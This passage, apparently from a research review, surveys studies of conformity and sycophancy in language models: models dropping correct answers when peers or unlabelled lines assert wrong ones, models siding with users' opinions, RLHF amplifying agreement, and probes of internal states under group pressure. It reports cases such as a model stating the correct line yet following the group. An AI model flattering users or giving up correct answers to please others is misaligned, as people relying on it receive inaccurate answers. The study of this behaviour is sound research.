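Hu and Qu tested this reading by changing how the text was described. When they presented the wrong answer as a retrieved reference, with no person involved, harmful revision reached 80.4 per cent, about the same as with the expert panel. The rate was 74.8 per cent when the source was an unknown webpage and 67.7 per cent when it was a corrupted log. In a smaller test with two models and two question sets, they used the same six identical lines each time and changed only a short label. Harmful revision was 97.0 per cent with no label, 91.5 per cent when the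 lines were labelled as coming from "a person" and 52.0 per cent when they were labelled as coming from an unrelated random string. The models evidently gave less weight to text described as meaningless, but they still followed it, or at least lost their correct answer, about half the time.

Hu and Qu conclude that most of the effect is informational in Deutsch and Gerard's sense. This fits Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's finding that frontier models adopt a group's word when it is plausible but not when it is absurd. It also fits the finding that models corrected 63.1 per cent of their wrong answers after seeing six lines that gave the right answer without a speaker, compared with 7.6 per cent when simply asked again.

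However, when the six lines without a speaker asserted the correct answer, the models still abandoned it in 25.7 per cent of the cases where they had already chosen it. A model that used the lines purely as evidence would have no reason to do that. Part of the floor is probably disruption, in which an odd block of text makes the model change its answer whatever the text asserts. The rate fell to 15.7 per cent with an expert panel, so the panel may have made the prompt easier to interpret as well as more authoritative.

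The same data cast doubt on an earlier result. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) found that, compared with an evenly split group, unanimous wrong peers increased harmful revisions much more than unanimous right peers increased corrections. Hu and Qu took their questions from the same pool, and when the answers were not attributed to a speaker, the two effects were nearly equal. Compared with an evenly split text, wrong lines added 22.2 points to harmful revisions and right lines added 23.1 points to corrections.

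### One source repeated, or several sources

Hu and Qu compared the influence of six people giving one answer each with that of one statement printed six times, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. If the models respond to the number of people who give an answer, the six people should have more influence.

| Harmful revision (%) | One line | Two lines | Three lines | Six lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bare line repeated | 91.6 | 83.0 | 81.4 | 74.7 |
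| Each line from a different named speaker | 51.3 | 67.2 | 68.6 | 62.7 |

At every length, the bare line misled the model more than the speakers did. Repeating the line made it less effective, perhaps because six identical lines begin to look like a fault in the prompt. Adding speakers did increase their effect, up to three. The floor in this experiment therefore depends on the answer being asserted at all, so "repeated answer" is a slightly misleading name for the cause.

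The levels in this table are not very reliable. Six bare lines produced 74.7 per cent here but 97.0 per cent in the test of source labels, with the same two models and the same two question sets. Hu and Qu warn against comparing levels across their experiments, and this 22.3-point gap is larger than the 12.9 points they attribute to the expert panel.

An independent experiment gives repetition a bigger part. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, asked 13 open-weight models about invented people, places and products, so that the models had no knowledge of their own to fall back on. Each prompt contained tables that disagreed about one fact. When a government agency vouched for one version and a social media user for the other, the models leaned towards the agency. The researchers then strengthened the social media side in three ways and measured how far the models' preference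 moved:

- Two different users each supplied an identical table. The preference moved by 33.9 points on average, enough for all 13 models to favour the social media version.
- One user supplied the same table twice. The preference moved by 30.0 points.
- Two users shared the heading of a single table. The preference moved by only 6.2 points, and the models still favoured the agency.

Adding a second source had little effect unless it also added a second copy of the text. The last two versions vary the number of sources and the number of copies independently, so they separate the two effects more cleanly than most conformity experiments do. However, the experiment tests competing documents, not a model's own answer against a group's. Even without repetition, every model in the experiment preferred a claim with a source to one without. Hu and Qu's models did not generally show this preference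 when the source was a numbered person.

People show a similar pattern, called the illusory truth effect, in which a statement seems truer if they have seen it before. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) tested for this effect in simulated social media feeds, collecting 336,000 ratings of 100 statements from four models. Gemma-3-4B judged repeated statements truer, and Llama-3.1-8B did so slightly. Repetition had no effect on the truth ratings of GPT-5-nano, which was mildly sceptical of repeated content. Susceptibility to repetition may therefore be common among small open-weight models but not universal among language models.

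### Evidence that the social setting matters

The opposite approach is to keep the peers' answers fixed and change the social situation. If only the text of the answers mattered, this change should have no effect. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito and colleagues, April 2026) tests this with a choice that has no right answer. The prompt places the model in a meeting of 20 people who must vote on whether to display an apple or a banana in a room. It gives the model a private preference, say for the apple, and adds that several other participants have informally said "Banana". The model then votes.

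The named and secret ballots differed by one sentence, which said either that everyone in the group would see the model's name and vote or that nobody would. With four peers, the named ballot raised conformity in GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 and Llama-3.1-70B, but not in GPT-5.1 or Llama-3.1-8B. However, GPT-5.1 changed its vote much more often when the prompt also said that the vote would count in its performance review. Telling the models that they would keep working with the same colleagues raised conformity in four of the six. Conformity could not rise in Llama-3.1-70B because it already followed the group every time under the named ballot.

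Bito and colleagues also gave the peers better information instead of making the vote more public. They told the model that the others had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting. Five models conformed more, but Llama-3.1-8B never followed its peers in any of these conditions. This is surprising, because the same model abandons 68.6 per cent of its correct answers when six unattributed lines contradict them. The instruction about its private preference may have influenced it more than the peers' opinions did.

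They also varied who spoke. A made-up record of past meetings showed one participant, agent_57, proposing something and the others agreeing. In four models, agent_57's opinion about the fruit then had more influence than the opinion of someone who wasn't in the record. In three models, a stranger wearing the same colour shirt as agent_57 also had some of this extra influence.

The answer was the same in each comparison, so it cannot explain these differences. Soffer and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion for questions with right answers, since models labelled Blue followed Blue peers about four times as often as Green peers. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) compared answers from friends or human experts with answers from other language models, and found that human experts had more influence than the other models.

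The fruit vote is still a narrow basis for general claims. Conforming does not reduce the model's accuracy, and most people would consider it sensible to go along with colleagues on a choice of fruit. The prompt also supplies the model's "private preference", so overriding it is different from giving up an answer that the model worked out. Bito and colleagues ran each prompt 120 times, but mostly with randomness turned off, so the repetitions show little about whether the results would hold for other wordings. Their early comparison of the models' internal activations suggests that the public ballot and the better-informed peers have different effects inside Llama-3.1-70B.

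These results are compatible with the speaker-free floor. A bare assertion can overturn most correct answers in small models, while a sentence about who is watching changes how readily larger models go along with a harmless preference. None of these studies combined the two designs, so how much a public vote would add to the floor on a factual question remains unmeasured.

### Answers that would have changed anyway

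In most of these experiments, the researchers write the peers' answers. The same attribution problem arises more naturally in debates between models, where several models answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. Observers often take the resulting agreement as a sign of influence. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checked how much of the change would have occurred without any exchange.

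Hao and colleagues had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and kept the 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. This gave 5,200 copy-question pairs. Each copy then answered again in three separate sessions, all starting from its original answer. In one it only reconsidered, in another it saw the other copies' answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning. They sorted the pairs by the weakest condition that changed the answer.

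| Pattern | Pairs | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed after reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 37.0 |
| Stable alone, adopted a peer's answer after seeing answers | 960 | 18.5 |
| Adopted a peer's answer only after seeing reasoning | 487 | 9.4 |
| Other changes | 143 | 2.8 |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4 |

Hao and colleagues use the term "strict conformity" only for the 960 pairs in the second row, or 29.3 per cent of the 3,277 that were stable with no peers present. More than half of the pairs that changed in any condition had also changed with no peers present. Fewer than a third of the strict cases (295) went from a right answer to a wrong one. In 349 a wrong answer became right, and in 316 one wrong answer replaced another.

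The 37 per cent figure should not serve as a general baseline, because it comes from questions on which copies of the same model had already disagreed, so the answers were unstable. The rate of change also depends on how the request is worded. On a different set of hard questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8 per cent of its answers when told simply to answer again and 16.7 per cent when told to reconsider. Rates varied even more among other models on MMLU-Pro, from 11.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74.1 per cent for Qwen3-Plus.

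A single reconsideration also does not filter out all instability. An answer that survives it once might have changed on another attempt and happened to match a peer's, which would make the count of strict conformity too high. More importantly for the question of speakers, the filter does not remove the effect of reading an answer. Hao and colleagues did not show their models the same answers without attributing them to peers, so an unknown part of the 29.3 per cent may belong to the speaker-free floor.

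A further experiment with one peer and 500 selected cases shows that the peer's influence depends on what it writes. GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer 64.4 per cent of the time when the peer only stated it, and 87.0 per cent when the peer gave a plausible argument specific to the question. Such arguments also raised adoption in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus. Compared with a plain assertion, generic reasoning that did not address the question raised GPT-4o's rate by 13.4 points but lowered DeepSeek's by 12.0. The peer was present in every version, so these differences come from the content and length of its message. The experiment did not control for length.

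### Uncertainty and the dual-process account

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both kinds of influence operate and that uncertainty determines the balance between them. The idea comes from theories that people weigh evidence carefully when they can and otherwise fall back on shortcuts, such as following the crowd.

Their test gives a model one clue of its own and the decisions of one to three advisers, some human and some AI. The model must choose between two equally likely possibilities, for instance appendicitis and diverticulitis. The prompt says how reliable everything is. Within a task, the clue and each adviser are correct with the same probability $q$. Bayes' rule then says exactly how much each should count. If $s$ is $+\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ for a signal favouring A and the negative of that for one favouring B, then

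$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = w_{\text{own}}\,s_{\text{own}} + w_{\text{others}}\sum_j s_j$$

with both weights equal to 1. A weight above 1 means that the model reads too much into a signal, and a weight below 1 that it reads too little. Zhong and colleagues estimated the weights from nine models, among them GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

| Task | Reliability $q$ | Own clue | Human advisers | AI advisers |
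|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Medical | 0.667 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Legal | 0.55 | 0.81 | 1.55 | 1.56 |

When the clues were fairly reliable, the models were cautious about all the evidence. When the clues were very weak, the models gave the advisers about twice the weight of their own equally reliable clue. When a single adviser contradicted the clue in the legal task, so the evidence was exactly balanced, the models followed their own clue only 40 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent in the investment task. Zhong and colleagues call this excess weight on the advisers "normative-like".

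The data do not fully support that label. Each level of reliability occurred in only one task, so the switch could come from the legal setting rather than from uncertainty. The weights also exaggerate small differences when signals are weak. A model that reports 60 per cent confidence where 55 is correct has doubled the log-odds, although it is only five points out. In the legal task, the models' average confidence in the likelier option was 57, 61 and 68 per cent where Bayes' rule gives 55, 60 and 65. This sensitivity does not explain why advisers outweighed the clue, but it means that a weight of 1.55 can reflect a difference of only a few points in confidence. The models also gave human and AI advisers the same weight, which offers no support for a specifically social motive. Zhong and colleagues leave open whether the models reproduce a pattern in human writing or have learned that agreement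 earns approval.

### Models that recognise the experiment

Many textbooks and web pages describe Asch's study, so the models' training data almost certainly includes it. A model that goes along with a wrong majority may therefore be reproducing the published result. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested this by running the line task twice, once as a routine group exercise and once identified in the prompt as a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. Five scripted participants gave the wrong answer before the model answered.

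When the task was presented as a routine exercise, three open-weight models showed almost no conformity. Naming the Asch experiment made no difference to Llama-3.1-8B or Llama-3.3-70B, but raised gpt-oss-120B's conformity rate from 0 to 83.3 per cent. When Bose replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols, which were unlikely to be in the model's training data, naming Asch still raised the rate from 0 to 39.2 per cent. In some answers, gpt-oss-120B identified the correct line but wrote that it would follow the group anyway, so in those cases it had not misjudged the lines.

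The explanation could be recognition, or it could be that the words "conformity experiment" work as an instruction, since they imply what a participant is supposed to do. Bose could have separated these explanations by giving the task a false label, such as the name of a different famous experiment, but has not yet done so. The result comes from only one of the three models, but it does show that mentioning the experiment in a prompt can create an effect where none existed.

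Most prompts do not name the experiment, but models can often guess what it is testing. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reviewed 576 simulations of social behaviour and gave their instructions to six frontier models, which correctly identified the purpose in 65.2 per cent of cases. Studies of conformity and peer influence were among the easiest to recognise. For about 84 per cent of those that could be assessed, at least half of the six models identified the purpose. An earlier trial with older models and a much smaller set of papers found an average recognition rate of 50.8 per cent.

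The same project repeated an earlier herding experiment in a less obvious form. The original prompt told the model how many others had chosen each answer. In the new version, the model joined a round-table discussion and had to infer the others' opinions from what they wrote. The odds that it changed its answer were about one and a half times as high in the original. The model may have changed its answer less often in the discussion because the experiment was better disguised, or because a discussion shows the majority less clearly than a count does.

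Even if a model can name an experiment when asked, the model may not be responding to that experiment while answering a question about chemistry. Hu and Qu's results also limit how much recognition can explain, because their models changed most of their answers when the prompt contained no participants and nothing resembling Asch's classroom. The objection is stronger for conformity that appears only when speakers are present, because a named ballot, a performance review and a row of unanimous colleagues are all familiar signs of a study of social pressure. Bito and colleagues did not check whether their models recognised such a study.

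## Does conformity come from pretraining or from later training?

In pretraining, a base model learns to predict text. Developers then normally train it on example instructions with good responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Next, in preference training, people or other models compare pairs of responses, and developers train the model to produce responses more like the preferred ones.

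The usual explanation for conformity is that preference training rewards agreement. The rival explanation is that pretraining already teaches models to continue a pattern of answers.

Conformity could begin in pretraining and grow in later training. Most of the evidence about training concerns agreement with a user, which may have a different origin from agreement with a group.

### Base models under group pressure

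Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base models with the instruction-tuned models made from them in four model families, under three conditions: named peers in the user's turn, unnamed peers in the user's turn, and named peers in the model's own turns. The base model conformed at least as much as the tuned one in 10 of the 12 combinations. If approval training were the main cause of conformity, the base models should have conformed much less than the tuned ones.

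That count uses only questions for which both versions, answering alone, gave the correct letter a probability above 0.8. The table shows the results without this precaution, using all the questions each version passed.

| Family | Questions passed, base / tuned | Named peers in user's turn, base / tuned (%) | Model's own turns, base / tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 203 / 400 | 75.9 / 75.8 | 100.0 / 97.8 |
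| Mistral-7B | 189 / 359 | 58.2 / 87.2 | 96.3 / 100.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 246 / 387 | 56.5 / 15.2 | 56.9 / 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 315 / 384 | 4.8 / 8.3 | 92.1 / 43.2 |

Tuned models pass more questions than base models, including harder ones, which makes their conformity rates look too high in comparison. On the questions that both versions of Qwen pass, each conforms to named peers in the user's turn 4.8 per cent of the time. When each version is scored on all the questions it passes, the rate is 4.8 per cent for the base model and 8.3 per cent for the tuned one. In the model's own turns, the rate on the shared questions falls from 92.0 per cent before tuning to 37.9 per cent after it, a larger drop than in the table.

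Both exceptions are in Mistral, where the base model's rates were still 58 and 96 per cent. The count of 10 also includes ties such as Qwen's, and the rates come from the models' internal states instead of their printed answers. Kumarappan and Mujoo credit approval training with Qwen's improvement, but the tuned models had also been through supervised fine-tuning, so their comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

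Zhu and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in printed answers, with peers who gave only a letter. Instruction tuning lowered conformity in all four model families they tested. The drop was large in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 but small in Mistral and Qwen2, whose base models conformed little. The researchers tested each version only on the questions it answered correctly on its own, so the base and tuned versions were not compared on the same set. If the tuned versions got harder questions, the measured drop would understate the true drop.

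### Firmer answers

A lower conformity rate after tuning does not necessarily mean that the group has less influence. The model may simply have started with a bigger lead for its own answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate the two by measuring how far a suggestion reduces that lead:

$$\text{push} = \log\frac{p_{\text{before}}(\text{own answer})}{p_{\text{before}}(\text{suggested answer})} - \log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{own answer})}{p_{\text{after}}(\text{suggested answer})}$$

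Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 0.85 and the suggested wrong answer 0.05, a log-odds lead of 2.8. Its tuned version gives them 0.99 and 0.003, a lead of 5.8. A suggestion that shifts both models by 4 toward the wrong answer makes only the base model switch. Both models would pass Kumarappan and Mujoo's 0.8 threshold, so using the same questions does not remove the difference in their leads.

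Yao and colleagues measured this lead in five families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Later training made the typical lead two to twenty times as large, while accuracy on three of the four question sets changed by only a few points. When a user wrote "I think the answer is X", the tuned models switched answers less often than their base models, although the suggestion shifted them no less. The study tested suggestions from only one person at a time. If suggestions from groups have the same effect, at least part of the protection that tuning appears to give comes from the larger lead, which would also make a model's wrong answers harder to correct.

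### Copying from false examples

Early evidence that pretraining alone can produce something like conformity comes from prompts that contain worked examples. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) gave models up to 40 examples of a classification task, all mislabeled in a consistent way, and then asked for the label of a new item. In its toy task, for instance, every vegetable might be labeled "sport".

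GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, averaged 65.5 per cent accuracy across 14 real datasets after correct examples and 37.4 per cent after false ones. On tasks with more than two labels, the false examples also made it favour the particular wrong label they implied, and this preference doubled as the number of examples rose to 40.

Halawi and colleagues traced part of this to a few attention heads, the units within an attention layer that draw information from earlier text. When the new item was "beet", these heads attended to the labels after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" and made those labels more probable. Disabling five of them, about 1 per cent of the total, closed 38.9 per cent of the accuracy gap between prompts with false examples and prompts with correct ones, while disabling five random heads barely helped. Three instruction-tuned models showed the same loss of accuracy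 in the late layers as the base models, so tuning had not removed the effect.

The parallel with conformity is incomplete. The false examples concern other items, and a model could reasonably treat 40 consistent labels as redefining the task. Peers answer the same question the model is given, so copying them takes less inference, but three peers are much weaker evidence that the task has changed.

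Yao and colleagues' 2026 results are closer to the conformity setting. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't say whether B is correct, but it still moved models towards B at least half as far as a professor's statement did, and sometimes just as far. In base models, attributing the suggestion to a professor or the user added only about one unit of log-odds. Much of a suggestion's influence on a base model therefore comes from the letter simply appearing in the prompt, which fits the high speaker-free floor that Hu and Qu found in tuned models.

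Base models copy, but they also take the source into account, giving more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. Yao and colleagues compared how base models and their released versions ranked ten pairs of suggestions, and the rankings agreed in 196 of 200 cases. Pretraining evidently teaches models something about whose claims to follow, as well as a tendency to repeat what is in the prompt.

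### How approval training can amplify agreement

None of this rules out a contribution from approval training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how it could strengthen a tendency that a model already has. They analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which developers first train a reward model to predict which responses raters prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. In the ideal case, the trained model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

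$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training pursues it. Now divide the responses into those that agree with a user's false belief and those that correct it. If $m_{\text{agree}}$ and $m_{\text{correct}}$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ in the two groups under the starting model, it follows that

$$\text{odds of agreeing after training} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}$$

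Suppose a model agrees 20 per cent of the time, so the odds of agreement are 1 to 4, and every agreeing response scores one point more than every correcting one. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds by 2.72 and the model agrees 40 per cent of the time. If agreeing responses score one point less instead, agreement falls to 8 per cent. A model that never agrees before training will still never agree afterwards, because training of this kind only reweights responses that the model could already give.

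Whether agreement earns a higher reward depends on the raters. Shapira and colleagues show that, under the standard model of how people choose between two responses, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses has the same sign as the raters' average log-odds of preferring the agreeing one. Raters can therefore prefer agreement in most pairs and still give it a lower average reward. If they choose the agreeing response 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs but only 1 per cent of the time in a tenth, the average is slightly negative, and weak training would reduce agreement.

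They also tested public reward models on prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, and the correcting responses did on the rest. When they sampled several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A model also agreed more often after RLHF than before it.

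Shapira and colleagues' argument applies to any behaviour, so preference training would amplify conformity if reward models scored the group's answer above the correct one. They did not measure whether reward models do this. The model they start from has usually already had supervised fine-tuning, so amplification does not show that the original tendency came from pretraining. Their result does not contradict Kumarappan and Mujoo's, because preference training could raise conformity after supervised fine-tuning had lowered it by a larger amount.

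### Sycophancy at each stage

A few developers publish a copy of their model after every stage of training, which lets researchers look for the amplification directly. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three such model families. The table shows two of the tests. One measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user argues against it. The other measures how often a model sides with the user's stated opinion, where 50 per cent is neutral.

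| Test and model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answer: SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Abandons correct answer: OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Abandons correct answer: Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with opinion: SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Sides with opinion: OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
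| Sides with opinion: Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

Later training made the models less likely to abandon correct answers and more likely to share the user's opinions. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest late increase, 11.7 points in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, came from a further stage that rewards answers checked by a program rather than a rater. Raters' approval may still have influenced the models through supervised fine-tuning, because models that had undergone preference training wrote much of the data.

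By contrast, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement on their test more than doubled during preference training. They then repeated that stage with parts of the data. Training on response pairs ranked by a GPT model reproduced less than half of the increase, while training on pairs that always treated one model's responses as better than another's produced a larger increase than the original. Across 15 further training runs, the student model became more sycophantic when the preferred responses came from a more sycophantic model than the rejected ones. Preference training can therefore increase agreement even if no rater rewards it.

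The line between pretraining and later training is blurred. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 30 model lineages through 741 saved copies and measured how often a user's opposing opinion overturned a moral verdict that the researchers had written into the conversation. In OLMo 3 7B, the gap between how often an opposing opinion and a neutral remark overturned the verdict jumped from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, just after the developers had added instruction data to the last part of pretraining. K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded from its first available copy, whereas Apertus 8B yielded little until supervised fine-tuning. From base to released model, the typical change was 11 points, up in some lineages and down in others.

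### Does yielding to a user have the same origin?

Yao and colleagues argue that sycophancy covers two behaviours with different origins. The first is following a claim that appears in the prompt before the model answers, and all their base models did this. The second is abandoning an answer when the user objects. When the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models dropped no more than a fifth of their answers at almost every level of firmness. The released models dropped more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6 and 52 per cent of their firmest ones.

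This seems to conflict with the high rates at which base models abandoned their answers in Yang and colleagues' test, but the users in that test argued for an alternative instead of merely objecting. Llama-3.1-8B, the base model of Tülu 3, abandoned 59 per cent of its correct answers there. In Yao and colleagues' test, it switched about half the time when the user named another option. Base models thus switch much less often after a bare objection than after a competing answer.

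A standard conformity prompt shows the peers' answers before the model gives its own, so conforming to them resembles the behaviour that Yao and colleagues trace to pretraining. When an experiment leaves the model's first answer visible and then shows the group's answers, conformity may also come from the habit that later training adds. A model could therefore conform in both designs for partly different reasons.

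Later training also affects which answers a model gives up. Huang and Cai tried to predict which verdicts the released Tülu 3 8B would abandon, after allowing for answers that changed without pressure. Using a copy from the model's own preference-training stage to make the predictions removed 85 per cent of the remaining error, compared with 19 per cent when they used a model trained differently from the same base. So two models can inherit a similar tendency to yield but yield on different questions. All of these predictions concern pressure from a single user, and nobody has repeated them with a group.

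## What can linear probes find inside a model under group pressure?

A model's answer shows whether it conformed, but not what information it held internally when it answered. With an open-weight model, researchers can record the residual stream while the model processes the peers' answers, then test what information the recording contains. The simplest tool for this is the linear probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from an internal state. Probe results are easy to misinterpret because a probe can succeed by using something that merely correlates with what the researcher is looking for.

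### Training a probe

Suppose the label is the correct answer letter. Training then takes five steps:

1. Run the model on a few hundred questions and record its state at one layer and one position, usually the last token before the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, each state is a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. Label every state with the correct letter for its question.
3. Fit a classifier that turns a state into four probabilities, one for each letter.
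4. Test the classifier on questions that played no part in the fitting.
5. Repeat the procedure with a new classifier at every other layer.

For a state $x$, the classifier computes

$$p = \text{softmax}(Wx + b)$$

$W$ holds 4,096 weights for each letter, one for each number in the state. To score a letter, the probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant from $b$. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Fitting changes $W$ and $b$ but not the language model. The probe is linear because each score is a weighted sum, so it can find only information stored in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

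The fourth step matters because a classifier with so many weights can usually fit 400 states perfectly, even if their labels are random. We can only tell whether it has learned something general by testing it on new questions.

Kumarappan and Mujoo trained probes of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with no peers in the prompt. At the position where the model's reply begins, the probes found the correct letter about 30 per cent of the time in the first few layers, 33 per cent at layer 9 and 79 per cent at layer 19. Chance is 25 per cent with four options, so the answer becomes linearly readable mostly between layers 9 and 19. These percentages also depend on the probe, since accuracy at layer 25 in the same model rose from 80 to 91 per cent when they used 1,200 questions instead of 400.

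For labels with two values, such as "gave way" and "held firm", researchers often report the AUROC, or AUC for short. This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

### Directions and the angles between them

A simpler method needs no fitting. The researcher averages the states recorded under one condition and subtracts the average under another:

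$$\delta = \bar{x}_{\text{group}} - \bar{x}_{\text{no group}}$$

The difference-in-means direction is the model's average state with a group minus its average state without one. For example, if a state had only two numbers, the model might produce (1, 1) and (3, 1) without a group, which average (2, 1). With a group, it might produce (4, 6) and (6, 4), which average (5, 5). The difference is (3, 4), and its length is 5.

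The probe classifies a new state, such as (5, 2), by multiplying each number by the matching number in the direction (3, 4), adding the products and dividing by the direction's length, 5. This gives a score of (5 × 3 + 2 × 4)/5 = 4.6. The average state scores 2 without a group and 7 with one. The new state is just above the midpoint of 4.5, so it looks slightly more like a state with a group.

Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity:

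$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

If pressure from a single user gave the direction (4, 3), its cosine with (3, 4) would be (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, so the two directions would be nearly the same. A cosine of 0 means perpendicular directions, such as (3, 4) and (−4, 3), and a cosine of −1 means opposite directions. Two random directions of 4,096 numbers each are almost always close to perpendicular, and their cosine typically differs from zero by about 0.016.

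A difference in means contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of prompts. Subtracting the mean state for bare questions from the mean state for group prompts therefore gives a direction that mixes the effects of the speakers, the repeated letter and the extra length. The speaker-free prompts that Hu and Qu used would make a better baseline for isolating the effect of the speakers.

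### A frozen probe under pressure

Kumarappan and Mujoo also used probes to examine how pressure affects the answer. They trained each probe on states recorded without peers in the prompt, froze its weights and applied it to states recorded with peers, using the forced prefix throughout. One question was what Kant considered good without qualification. Without peers, the model chose D, a good will. After three peers had argued for A, right action, the probe at the final layer gave A a probability of 81 per cent.

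| What the prompt contains | Accuracy of the frozen probe at the final layer (%) |
|---|---|
| Three weak arguments, no names | 88.5 |
| Three strong arguments, no names | 63.0 |
| Three weak arguments from named peers | 53.0 |
| One user insisting on the wrong answer | 35.5 |
| Three strong arguments from named peers | 18.75 |
| Three strong arguments in the model's own turns | 1.5 |
| Three strong arguments as tool output | 0.75 |

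The probe found the correct letter for 75 of the 400 questions with named peers, and for 6 when the arguments appeared in the model's own turns. If pressure had only made the state random, the probe would have been guessing and would have found about 100, give or take 9. A classifier can score this far below chance only if the state contains information that leads it away from the right letter. Kumarappan and Mujoo call this substitution, meaning that the state now represents another answer. The top row of the table helps to rule out the possibility that any added text would confuse a probe trained on short prompts, because the probe was still 88.5 per cent accurate after three weak arguments.

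A score above 25 per cent does not rule out substitution. The 35.5 per cent for the insistent user could come from a state that encoded the wrong letter on 64.5 per cent of the questions and the right one on the rest, or from noise on most questions. Counting how often the probe picked the letter the peers had named would be more informative, because noise should spread the errors over all three wrong letters.

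Substitution is also least surprising at the final layer, because the model's answer comes directly from it. If the model is about to write A, a probe for the answer letter should find A. The low scores thus confirm that the model's output has changed, but they do not show that the correct answer has disappeared from every other layer and position. The conformity rates that Kumarappan and Mujoo report also come from internal states, so their close match with the probe results is not independent confirmation.

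### Do different kinds of influence have different directions?

Deutsch and Gerard's distinction between informational and normative influence raises the question of whether a model represents a public vote differently from a well-informed peer. Bito and colleagues studied this in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, using the vote on whether to display an apple or a banana. They recorded the residual stream of Llama-3.1-70B just before it began its reply and, without training a probe, computed two differences, one between a named and a secret ballot and the other between peers who had seen the room and peers who had not.

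The cosine between the two directions was negative up to about layer 25 of the model's 80. It rose rapidly in the last five layers, where the researchers suggest that both conditions share the processing that produces the output. They conclude that the two kinds of conformity may be represented differently in the earlier layers, and describe the analysis as ongoing.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Each direction reflects a change to one sentence in the prompt, and the two sentences are about different things, a ballot and a room. Sentences on different subjects would probably give different directions even if neither affected the vote. The two sentences were also in different places, the ballot sentence in the system prompt and the room sentence in the user's turn. Bito and colleagues could have compared the directions from two wordings of the same ballot rule to find how low a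 cosine must be to indicate more than a change of wording.

The recording position is also a problem. The model had to reply in a fixed format that opens with a bracket, so it was recorded when it was about to write punctuation, not the name of a fruit. The comparison also averages over all votes in a condition, without separating those that followed the group from those that did not.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, derived steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using seven prompt styles for each. Different styles produced clearly different directions for the same behaviour, but those directions changed the model's behaviour about equally well. Two directions can therefore differ clearly without belonging to separate mechanisms.

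Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Bito and colleagues, though about a different pair of influences. They compared pressure from one authoritative user with that from three agreeing agents in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and InternLM3-8B. They then projected the models' states just before the reply onto the two dimensions that preserve the most variation. In all three models, the two kinds of pressure moved the state away from its neutral position in directions less than 90 degrees apart, which they interpret as a shared "compliance subspace".

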